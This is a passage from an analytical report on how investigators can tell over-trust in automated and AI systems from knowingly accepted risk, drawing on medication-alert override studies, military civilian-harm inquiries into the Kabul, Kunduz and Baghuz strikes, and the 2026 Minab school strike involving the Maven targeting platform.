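| "Will monitor as recommended" | 121 | 43 (35.5%) |
| "Will adjust dose as recommended" | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| "Patient has already tolerated combination" | 78 | 63 (80.8%) |

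A doctor who promises to monitor a patient accepts the risk on the condition that someone watches for harm. In nearly two-thirds of these cases the monitoring didn't happen, so the patient faced a larger risk than the record implied. Some doctors may have meant to order the test and forgotten, while others may have picked whichever reason closed the window. A reviewer can't tell the two apart from the record, but can at least find out how often a particular doctor kept such promises.

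A prescriber who records no reason for a decision may still have had one. Prescribers chose "other" and left the explanation blank in 80 cases, but the researchers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them. Often the patient had taken both drugs before.

Records from two hospitals in Riyadh contained much less information about why doctors overrode alerts. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, found that doctors there overrode 95.2% of about 4.4 million alerts. Of these overrides, 37.7% were recorded as having no reason selected. Another 43.3% were recorded as "physician approved override", which only repeats that a doctor overrode the alert. About four in five overrides therefore had no explanation on record. Doctors typed their own explanation in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and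 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Yet two pharmacists who reviewed 307 of the Riyadh overrides judged 79% appropriate. An override can be medically sound even if the doctor never read the warning. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, a study of 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, only 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all of them unread would have been right about 93% of the time, so a high rate of appropriate overrides is poor evidence that a doctor weighed each risk.

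The standard for "appropriate" also varies. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between hospitals and alerts, but the reviewers in each study also wrote their own criteria. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely (kappa 0.79 to 0.97), which shows that they applied their criteria consistently but not that the criteria were right.

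Many of the reasons doctors give for overriding an alert are plans to deal with it later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a blood pressure warning for patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times, and in 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. None of those answers means the doctor had considered the risk and found it acceptable.

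Hospitals could ask doctors for fewer and better reasons for dismissing alerts, but there would still be many low-value alerts to dismiss. PSNet's article on alert fatigue notes that developers have been reluctant to remove them because they fear being sued if a patient is harmed without a warning. Keeping these alerts protects developers but adds to the number doctors must dismiss.

Another design requires a second action instead of a reason. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes software for children's prescriptions that made doctors retype any dose outside the permitted range. Its designers reasoned that a doctor with a good reason to override the limit could still have typed the wrong number. In the San Francisco case, this might have worked if the resident had needed to retype the total dose of about 6,160 mg. If she had needed to retype only the number she first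 entered, she could have typed 160 again without noticing anything wrong.

### Newer clinical AI

Language models can fail in ways that a dose limit or a bar code cannot. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians found 178 failures across 148 patients in a model's medication reviews. For 51 patients, the model was overconfident when it should have looked for more information. In one case, it correctly flagged that a patient was taking methotrexate with a painkiller that can interact with it, and recommended withholding the methotrexate. But it missed that stopping the drug could bring back a serious condition and that a specialist should decide.

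This was an evaluation of the model, so it is not evidence of how often doctors would have followed the bad advice, but it does show what an incident review would have to look for. The model was right about the interaction, and a doctor who checked it would have found support. The missing question was who had started the methotrexate and why. Automation bias would be a good explanation only if the doctor could have found the answer in the patient's file.

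Reviewers should also be careful about inferring over-trust from working conditions. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) write in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has usually been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. But *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that trials of clinicians given wrong AI advice have produced mixed results on time pressure. A busy shift is a reason to ask whether the doctor had time to check the advice, but it cannot by itself show what the doctor believed.

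Experience with a tool is another uncertain guide. In an interview excerpted in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to hold a doctor responsible for an AI error when the system "was right the last 20 times". But a system that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting 20 answers in a row right (0.95^20), and one that is wrong 10% of the time has about a 12% chance. A doctor who concluded from such a run that the system was almost never wrong would have over-trusted it, but the hospital could have corrected her by telling her the measured error rate.

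## What do civilian-harm assessments ask, and what do they leave out?

After an air strike, the military may not know whether it killed any civilians, whereas a hospital usually knows that its patient received the wrong dose. The military's first inquiry therefore has to find out whether civilians died, and it can end there, without anyone asking why the people involved chose the wrong target.

### Three kinds of inquiry

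US forces begin with a civilian harm assessment, formerly called a credibility assessment. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023) sets out the procedure. A team at the regional command gathers reports from troops, intelligence agencies, aid groups, the media and the public, and looks for US operations that match the time and place. If it finds one, it decides whether the operation "more likely than not" harmed civilians. It can reach that conclusion without examining any imagery.

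A commander can also order an administrative investigation instead of an assessment or after one. Army Regulation 15-6 sets the Army's rules for these investigations, and the other services have their own. If assessors find credible information about a crime, they must suspend the assessment, preserve the evidence and notify the military's criminal investigators.

| Inquiry | Main question | Standard of proof | Usual evidence |
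|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian harm assessment | Did US forces harm civilians, and how many? | More likely than not | Strike records and outside reports, sometimes video or witnesses |
| Administrative investigation | What went wrong, and did anyone fall short? | Greater weight of the evidence | Statements from those involved, logs, video, orders |
| Criminal investigation | Did someone commit a crime? | Beyond reasonable doubt, to convict | The same records, plus forensic evidence and interviews with suspects |

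The standards for an assessment and an administrative investigation are nearly the same, so the main difference is in the questions investigators must answer. Instruction 3000.17 lists documenting the causes of harm among the purposes of an assessment, and it calls for lessons learned. But an assessor can meet the requirement to explain how the harm happened by reporting that a bomb meant for a weapons store hit a family's house. The data that commands must keep cover the date, place, target, munition, units and casualties, but not what the people who approved the strike believed or how sure they were. If the benefits agency held an inquiry like this, it could close the case after confirming that the claimant lost his flat because the payment was stopped.

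An administrative investigation is therefore usually the first chance to separate over-trust from accepted risk. The Instruction required the Army to lead work on shared guidance for these investigations, including a minimum list of questions. That list would be a natural place to ask what error rate the operators expected.

Even if investigators asked, the answer might not reach the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre. When commands send the centre lessons from an investigation, they have to leave out findings about individuals' personal accountability. This should make people more willing to talk, as it does with accident boards. But a finding that an officer suspected the target was wrong could easily count as one about personal accountability, and the centre would then learn about the mistake without learning whether anyone had suspected it.

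### The 2022 reforms and what remains of them

The Instruction grew out of the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, released in August 2022 with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The plan called for red teams to challenge the identification of a target before a strike.

It also called for standard terms to describe how certain a judgement is. If one analyst uses "probable" to mean 60% and another to mean 90%, a commander can't tell how much risk he is accepting, and investigators can't work it out later. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Joint Staff's work on these terms might not achieve what the plan intended, but the Joint Staff disagreed.

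By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. That month, two senior officials proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the civilian-protection centre. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the DoD Inspector General found that much of the work had stopped. The Army had ended funding for a shared database of civilian-harm reports, and the department had not fully achieved any of the 11 objectives by its September 2025 deadline.

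The programme's staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen by the start of the Iran war in 2026, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). In April 2026, the Pentagon's policy chief proposed rebuilding it with 70 full-time posts. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the centre itself shrank from 40 people to nine. Officials told the outlet that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

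The rules remain in place. The Department of War's *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026), a June memo issued under the Pentagon's new secondary name, still cites Instruction 3000.17 as policy. Federal law still requires the department to have a policy on civilian casualties and comply with it. The inspector general warned that the department may be unable to comply because it lacks many of the people and tools the policy depends on. The Joint Staff replied that the department was still meeting its legal requirements.

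### How thorough are the investigations?

*In Search of Answers*, the best-known study of these inquiries, predates the reforms. Researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School analysed 228 reports of military investigations into alleged civilian casualties and found large inconsistencies in when and how the military investigated. Investigators had inspected the site in only 16% of the cases reviewed, according to The Intercept (2020). According to The Nation's summary of the findings (2024), they interviewed American military witnesses but almost entirely ignored survivors and relatives.

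Some of this is understandable, since investigators often can't safely visit a place that their own side has just bombed. But local accounts can help identify over-trust, which requires contrary evidence that the analyst could have found. Survivors can't know what an analyst was thinking, but local people often know what there was to find. If a neighbour reports that children played in a courtyard all afternoon, investigators can check whether the drone's camera could have shown them. If investigators speak only to the strike team, they learn only what the team noticed, and a team that trusted its information too much will have missed contrary evidence.

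### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike on a white Toyota Corolla in a Kabul courtyard killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The strike team believed that the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was about to bomb the airport for ISIS-K, the local branch of Islamic State. Ahmadi was an engineer for an aid organisation, and the containers in his car held water. The military called the strike "righteous" until a *New York Times* investigation showed otherwise.

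The Air Force's inspector general then reviewed the strike and attributed it to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and interpret evidence in ways that fit an existing belief. He found no violation of law, including the law of war.

Much of the public evidence comes from an earlier investigation by US Central Command, which oversaw the operation. The command finished it within two weeks but released 66 partly redacted pages only in January 2023, after the *Times* sued. Intelligence reports had warned that ISIS-K would attack the airport with a white Corolla and a motorcycle. A deadly attack there three days earlier had made the warning more alarming. Drones then spotted a white Corolla heading for what analysts took to be an ISIS-K compound, and three or four drones followed the car for eight hours.

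Almost everything the driver did seemed to analysts to confirm the warning. They took his many stops for an attempt to avoid cameras, and they judged that his cargo was explosives partly because he loaded it carefully. A motorcycle that appeared nearby also seemed to fit the warning. When he reached the courtyard and someone shut the gate, they concluded that he was preparing the attack.

But such signs are evidence of a bomb only if bombers show them more often than other drivers do. Suppose the chance that this was the right car started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If bombers are twice as likely as other drivers to show each of four independent signs, the odds rise to 4 to 1 (¼ × 2⁴), or a probability of 80%. If aid workers make stops, carry containers and shut gates as often as bombers do, the probability is still 20% after eight hours of watching. The analysts seem to have counted the signs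 without asking how common they were among innocent people.

The finding of confirmation bias is therefore well supported. It differs from automation bias because people formed the initial belief from intelligence reports and interpreted the video themselves. Rebecca Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, gives a clearer example of automation bias. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after the ship's combat system labelled it a fighter jet. She argues that the crew deferred to the label despite contradictory data, such as the plane's size.

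Confirmation bias also doesn't rule out risk acceptance in Kabul. After commanders approved the strike, a new report indicated that the suspected bombing would not happen until the next day. The team struck anyway because it didn't want to lose sight of the car. Its members may have been so sure of the target that the delay seemed irrelevant, or they may have had some doubt and decided that losing a real bomber was the greater danger.

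The analysts' statements give some evidence of both bias and deliberate risk acceptance. One told investigators that the risk of failing to stop an attack had "weighed heavily", which suggests the analyst was weighing one kind of error against another. Another felt confident that the strike had saved countless lives. A commander who was 95% sure of the target and one who was 60% sure but feared another airport bombing could have given the same order. Confirmation bias explains why such an estimate would be too high, but investigators would also have to ask what the estimate was and how low it would have had to be for the commander to hold fire.

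Central Command's conclusion that the errors were "unavoidable given the circumstances" is hard to accept, because the drones had followed the car for eight hours and the released documents record no attempt to check its number plate or identify the driver. If the late report was right, there was also more time to do both. The command's conclusion is more convincing for the final moments, when trees and an overhang hid part of the courtyard and one analyst saw more movement from the house only when it was too late to react.

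The finding of no violation is easier to defend, but it doesn't show whether an officer over-trusted the intelligence or knowingly accepted some chance of error, since either officer could meet the legal test. Under the law of war, the attackers must have had a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was military, given the information available at the time. The Pentagon's manual allows an attack despite some doubt.

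Critics object that findings like this leave nobody responsible. Task & Purpose's *The military keeps finding it did nothing wrong when it investigates itself* (2021) cites Kabul among several cases where the military used investigations to absolve itself instead of holding senior leaders accountable. Crootof thinks the high bar for war crimes is appropriate, but argues that it creates a loophole for accidents, because neither international nor US law gives the victims a remedy. She proposes compensating them whether or not anyone committed a crime.

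### Kunduz: doubts on the record

In October 2015, a US gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Central Command blamed human errors made worse by failures of process and equipment. Crew members had voiced doubts to each other during the mission, so investigators had a much better record of those doubts than they would later have in Kabul.

The crew was looking for a building that Taliban fighters were using. Their plane had moved farther away because they believed they were under threat, which made its targeting less accurate. The coordinates led their sensors to an empty field, so they searched nearby and found a large compound, which was the hospital. The navigator questioned the mismatch. When the sensor operator entered the coordinates again, the system pointed to a different building, which was the correct target.

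The sensor operator was also concerned that nobody at the first compound was doing anything hostile. The crew asked for a better description, was told that the target had an arch-shaped gate, and decided that the hospital's gate matched. Their infrared sensors couldn't show the coloured markings that identified the hospital.

The system was right the second time, but the crew preferred a vague verbal description. They had some reason to distrust the coordinates after the first result, so their error was closer to trusting the system too little. A reviewer who knew only that the crew had relied on faulty equipment might suspect automation bias instead.

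The crew recognised that they might have the wrong building, but they asked for clarification and apparently believed that the answer had resolved their doubt. Their initial doubt therefore doesn't show that they accepted the risk of hitting the wrong building. NATO's investigation found no evidence that they knew the building was a hospital. The military took administrative or disciplinary action against 16 people but opened no criminal investigation.

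### What AI makes harder

No investigator in these two cases had to establish why a model had recommended a target. An article in Just Security argues that AI will make it harder to work out what users knew, partly because systems can behave unpredictably and partly because programmers and engineers may make important choices long before a strike. It also points out that digital logs could give investigators a fuller account than they have had before. Several problems could limit that benefit.

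A system may merge several sources into a single recommendation. Suppose a display shows that three sources identify a building as an arms depot, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together one time in 1,000 (0.1³). If all three rely on the same old report, they will be wrong together one time in ten. An officer who sees only that three sources agree could underestimate the risk a hundredfold. Before deciding that she over-trusted the system, investigators would need to know whether she could have discovered the common source.

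A developer may also update the model between a strike and its investigation, so running the same data again may produce a different recommendation. The new recommendation would be poor evidence of what the officer saw, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that she ignored a warning the earlier version never gave.

Secrecy is a further obstacle. The military may classify the intelligence behind a recommendation, and a contractor may treat details of the model as a trade secret. An investigator might then see the officer's decision and the system's output but not the test results that show how often such outputs were wrong. Without those results, the investigator cannot judge whether the officer's trust in the system was reasonable, or whether a commander had accepted a known error rate, as reporting on Israel's Lavender system suggests commanders did.

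AI may also help to prepare the information that officers use to check a target. The Pentagon's civilian-protection centre has developed an assistant that analyses data about the civilians in an area. In one Army exercise, it cut the time needed for this analysis by 97%, according to The Intercept. Planners could then consider civilians in strikes where they previously had no time to. But if an officer checks one system's recommendation against another system's summary, and both draw on the same outdated map, she hasn't verified the target, so investigators would have to examine both systems.

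### Who should investigate?

The law of war requires states to act against violations, whether or not AI was used, and they can hardly do so without investigating them. The law doesn't prescribe a method, and according to Just Security, states have wide discretion over how they investigate their own conduct.

The duty is limited, however, because harm to civilians is not in itself a violation. According to the article, investigators have to distinguish a foreseen but permissible risk from harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and from harm that someone should have foreseen and prevented. Over-trust might fall into either of the last two groups. A knowingly accepted risk might be permissible, or someone should perhaps have prevented it. A strike that looks like an honest mistake may raise no suspicion of a violation. Whether anyone asks why it happened then depends largely on policies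 such as Instruction 3000.17, and on having the staff to carry them out.

The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Series* explains that the armed forces that caused the harm normally conduct the first investigation. They can see classified video, question the crew under orders and understand how a strike is supposed to work, while outsiders may have to wait months for heavily redacted documents. According to ProPublica, some opponents of the 2022 reforms argued that extra oversight could make commanders slower to adapt their operations.

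The case for independent investigators rests partly on how the military has handled past incidents. Ramming Chappell (2024) describes a US air strike on a crowd at Baghuz, Syria, during the campaign against Islamic State. The military initially counted about 70 dead. An Air Force lawyer flagged the strike as a possible war crime, which triggered a duty to investigate, but no investigation followed at the time. The Pentagon reviewed the strike after it became public, then classified the whole review and released a two-page summary. Inkstick's *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation* criticises the summary for not revealing whether investigators had spoken to any survivors.

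Independence matters even more when the question is whether someone accepted a risk. Under Instruction 3000.17, the people who assess a strike must not have been directly involved in it, but their commander or the commander's delegate approves the report. If that commander also approved the AI system after seeing its error rate, a subordinate would have to investigate whether the commander had knowingly accepted the risk of errors. It would be much safer for the subordinate to conclude that an analyst had trusted the system too much.

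In Kabul, journalists showed that the driver was innocent while the military was still defending the strike, but it was military investigators who questioned the analysts about what they had seen and believed. An investigator with full security clearance who reports to someone outside the chain of command could combine the journalists' independence with the military's access. For an AI-assisted strike, the investigator would also need to be independent of whoever approved the system and have access to the contractor's records as well as the military's.

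## Was the Minab school strike over-trust or accepted risk?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The US military was using an AI-enabled platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, to help plan its strikes. The Pentagon has investigated but had published no findings by late November. Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials, who describe failures at several levels.

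### The strike and the inquiry

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media counted 182 dead, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

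The school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. In satellite images from 2013, the two shared one site. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says that images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. The school also had a website, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Someone checking the target could therefore have found contrary evidence, which must be available for an error to be called automation bias.

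US officials have said little in public about what went wrong. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, testified in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. That description is hard to reconcile with the fence between the school and the base. Airwars notes that the US has said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base but has not formally admitted harming civilians. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the missile was American. In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or a US mistake might have been the cause, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

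The military seems to have known more than this early on. According to Cohen's sources, it completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment within a week, and these indicated that the US was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, which the sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

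A US official gave Cohen a different explanation. The Pentagon had assigned a general from outside Central Command to investigate, and the official said this inquiry was meant to replace the third stage. The general's report reached Central Command in April. The official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That is a plausible reason for a long investigation, but a weaker one for publishing nothing, since the military could have released an interim account.

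In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings and a plan to prevent another such strike. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date, and on 26 November O'Connor reported that the findings were still unpublished.

### How did a school stay on the target list?

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said the site was probably on a list that the US had built up over decades. On their account, it was a "deliberate target", meaning one selected in advance from intelligence and satellite imagery. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

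The military's main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report on investigators' findings. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its database entry, which still described a naval facility.

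Old satellite images do not fully explain this. The imagery behind the strike was seven years old, according to *New York Times* reporting cited by The Decoder, which would date it to about 2019. But the fence was visible by 2016. If both dates are right, the images should have shown that the school was separate from the base. Either nobody looked closely at them, or somebody did and did not recognise what the fence meant.

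Maven's part in choosing the school is harder to establish. The platform combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and can suggest targets and help staff rank them. It also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. Albergotti writes that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, which would not include a building already on file. But the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in the campaign.

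Both accounts could be true, because software can move an old entry up a list that people wrote. A reviewer who trusted that ranking relied on an AI output. But if the reviewer trusted the words "naval facility", which a person had typed years earlier, they would have made much the same mistake with a paper file, and changing the AI would not necessarily prevent it.

### The reported evidence for each explanation

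| Evidence for over-trust | Evidence for accepted risk |
|---|---|
| Media reports attribute the strike partly to over-reliance on AI, as O'Connor notes | Commanders bypassed warnings that target intelligence was badly out of date, Cohen's sources said |
| Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, Albergotti reports | The warnings asked for re-verification and were built into the platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab |
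| Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry, The Decoder reports | The Pentagon had cut most of its civilian-protection staff before the war |

The bypassed warnings are the most direct evidence for either explanation. CNN reported in July that senior commanders had gone ahead with strikes despite the warnings, and two of its sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If that is right, someone knew of a risk, had a way to reduce it and decided not to, which is close to the definition of risk acceptance.

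Still, "expediency" is the sources' word for other people's motives, and it could fairly describe either accepted risk or over-trust. A commander who dismissed the warning thinking "some of these entries may be wrong, but we can't wait" accepted a risk, while one who dismissed it thinking "these notices appear on everything, and the list is sound" over-trusted the list. Dismissing the warning would have saved time in both cases.

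The second commander is plausible because old data was not unusual. The Decoder reports that some of the military's target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. If a large share of entries carried similar warnings, officers may have treated them much as the doctors in Riyadh treated medication alerts. A warning on only a few entries would have been much harder to overlook.

The time that Maven saves is weaker evidence for over-trust than it may seem. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target. A reviewer may therefore distrust an entry but have no time to check it, in which case the fault lies with whoever set the pace. Over-trust would be a better explanation if the reviewer had time to compare images but didn't think it necessary.

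The attackers also had some control over the pace, since they chose when the war began. Suppose 300 targets carried a warning and re-verifying each took an analyst two hours. Thirty analysts could have finished in 20 hours. The real numbers may have been far larger, and The New Arab reports that analysts could not update everything before the strikes. But the commanders could also have left unverified targets off the first day's list, and a school building that had been on file for years would probably still have been there after a check.

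The staff cuts show that the Pentagon gave civilian protection less priority, but not that anyone considered how many more mistaken strikes would follow. They are therefore better evidence of how the risk grew than of a decision to accept it.

The 2019 note is evidence of a broken connection between two systems, not of over-trust or accepted risk. The analyst who wrote it had seen that the site had changed, so they did not over-trust the database. Commanders can't have accepted a risk based on a note that never reached them. However, managers who knew the connection was broken and didn't fix it may have accepted a risk of their own.

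### Does it matter that humans made the decision?

In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame, not AI. They said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and publicly available information about the school. Software might well have caught both, since a simple internet search would have turned up the school. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though this was not an official finding.

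Neither statement rules out automation bias, which is an error that humans make. The pilots who followed the automated checklist in the 1992 simulation also made the final decision themselves. We can know that an officer approved the Minab strike without knowing what the officer was relying on. The early account is more useful as a warning against assuming that an AI invented the target, because the database error seems to be much older than Maven.

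The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare the target list with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This check would probably have helped a reviewer who had no reason to doubt the entry, but it would have done less for a commander who was already dismissing warnings. If CNN's sources are right, the military had an alert and needed a rule about who could override it.

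The legal position doesn't settle the question either. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the US had committed a war crime by attacking a civilian site, according to EconoTimes. The US has said it never intentionally targets civilians. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) treats the strike as an intelligence failure and argues that the law of armed conflict requires the US to learn from it. The senators' letter cited a duty to take all feasible precautions. Checking a flagged target before a planned attack looks like a feasible precaution, whether the person who skipped the check was overconfident or in a hurry.

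### Asking the three questions at each level

For Minab, investigators would have to ask at least four groups the three questions: what they believed about the error rate, whether they saw this case as doubtful, and whether they had the authority to run the risk.

The analyst who saw in 2019 that this entry was wrong had no authority to accept the risk of leaving it that way. It matters whether the analyst knew that the note would not reach the target database. An analyst who assumed that the two systems were connected trusted them too much to pass on messages, which is different from trusting their information about Minab. The people who later reviewed the building may have read "naval facility" and looked only for signs of one, much as the Kabul team interpreted a driver's errands as preparations for a bombing.

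**Target reviewers** would have looked at the site in the last day or two before the strike. Albergotti's account is fairly sympathetic to them, since without an older image for comparison they had little reason to doubt the entry. Reviewers who noticed anything odd commonly requested a computer comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did so here. If reviewers had been told that the software checks the age of intelligence, they could reasonably have been reassured when it gave no warning, but not if they knew that it does no such check.

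An accuracy figure for Maven would answer the first question only if it covered the right kind of error. Military Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Those figures measure how well Maven recognises what is in an image, not how often a building on the target list has changed use since someone last checked. An officer could know them and still have no idea how likely it was that a "naval facility" had become a school.

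**Commanders** are the most likely to have accepted a risk, because they reportedly received the warnings and had the authority to order strikes. It is less certain that they could also waive re-verification, which would depend on Central Command's procedures.

It is harder to judge whether a commander doubted a particular target when he approved a long list. Suppose again that 300 targets carried a warning, and that each had a 1% chance of having become a civilian site. The commander might never have thought about Minab, but he should have expected about three civilian sites on the list, and the chance of at least one would have been about 95% (1 − 0.99^300). If he knew those figures and approved the list anyway, he accepted that the US would almost certainly hit a civilian site somewhere, even if he didn't doubt any particular target. If he thought the rate was one in 100,000, he over-trusted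 the list. Investigators could not work out which rate he had in mind from a warning that only described the data as old.

There was also an optional process, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but *The Decoder* reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting. A commander's decision to decline an offer of vetting would be strong evidence of a deliberate choice. If staff vetted the school and approved it as a target, the commander had a much better reason to trust the entry.

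The Pentagon had been told of the general problem. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described long-standing deficiencies in the target database, and the database's replacement was years behind schedule. The Pentagon had the authority to fund repairs, delay the use of old entries or accept the risk. Continuing to use the old entries was arguably risk acceptance under the broader US definition. Under ISO's definition, investigators would need proof that an official had considered how often the old data might lead to a mistaken strike and judged that rate tolerable.

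An investigation could therefore well reach different findings for the commanders and the reviewers. The reporting so far better supports risk acceptance as the explanation for the commanders' decisions, provided that CNN's sources described the warnings accurately. Over-trust is a reasonable hypothesis for the reviewers, but whether it is correct depends on what they saw and what they thought the software had checked.

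### Which records would settle it?

Most of the missing evidence is specific enough that investigators could look for it by name.

| Record | Would support over-trust | Would support accepted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the warning | A routine notice shown on most entries | A notice that the Minab entry was years old and needed checking |
| Who dismissed it, and how | A reviewer cleared hundreds at once as a formality | A commander dismissed it after staff explained the danger |
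| Reason entered | "Target confirmed", with no new check behind it | "No time to re-verify before the strike" |
| Requests for vetting or image comparison | Nobody asked, because the entry seemed reliable | Staff asked and a commander refused |
| Training and guidance on Maven | Staff had been told that it detects outdated intelligence | Staff had been told that it does not |

No single row would be enough to tell over-trust from accepted risk. A commander might type "target confirmed" to avoid admitting to a shortcut, and a reviewer might have ignored the training. The first two rows matter most because they would show whether the warning reached someone who could act on it. If a junior reviewer cleared the warning and the commander never saw it, the strongest evidence that the commander accepted the risk would largely disappear.

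Outsiders can't obtain these records. *‘They never came home’* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reports that bereaved families and survivors described the attack at a first civil hearing in Tehran in November. Their testimony can help establish what was at the site and what anyone looking would have seen, but not what was on an American officer's screen.

The military's investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Cohen's sources said that Central Command had restricted the results to a handful of officers. The interviews took place after everyone knew that children had died, so an officer who had waived a check would have had good reason to remember trusting the list instead. If the platform logged who dismissed the warning and the reason they gave, that entry was made before the strike, so knowledge of the deaths could not have influenced it.

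## What if the organisation knew the error rate and approved the system?

The public does not know whether anyone formally accepted the risk of using old target data before the Minab strike. Some organisations require an official to sign for such a risk before anyone uses a dangerous system. The signature can be evidence that the organisation accepted a risk, but it is very little evidence of what the operator believed.

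### How formal risk acceptance works

The US Department of Defense uses the standard *MIL-STD-882E* to manage safety risks in weapons, vehicles and other equipment. Engineers first look for hazards, which are conditions that could lead to an accident. They then rate the accident's severity and probability, and look up the combination in a table.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
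|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Engineers should remove the hazard if they can. Otherwise they should reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level that cost, schedule and performance allow, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing. Someone must then accept the remaining risk, and greater risks need approval from someone more senior. When the Pentagon issued this edition in 2012, its policy let a programme manager accept low and medium risks. Serious risks went to an executive overseeing several programmes, and high risks to the service's top acquisition official. A representative of the equipment's users must also agree before anyone accepts a serious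 or high risk.

An earlier edition used the term "residual mishap risk". The 2012 edition dropped it because the Pentagon had begun to require risk acceptance before any exposure to a hazard, which can include tests run before safeguards are finished.

The risk rating depends heavily on what the probability refers to. The head of the benefits agency's fraud unit signed off on 20 wrongly stopped payments a month. Suppose one in 50 of those leads to a claimant losing his home, or about five homes a year. The agency screens 1.2 million claims a year, so the chance is about four in a million per claim, which an official could fairly call remote. For the system as a whole, something that happens five times a year is frequent. If the agency rates losing a home as critical, the risk is medium when calculated per claim and high when calculated for the whole system. A middle manager could sign for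 a medium risk, but a high one would need the most senior official. A reviewer therefore has to check how the probability was calculated as well as who signed.

A signed acceptance is good evidence that a particular official agreed to a stated risk on a certain date. It doesn't prove that the risk estimate was right, and it proves almost nothing about the operator, who may never have seen the document.

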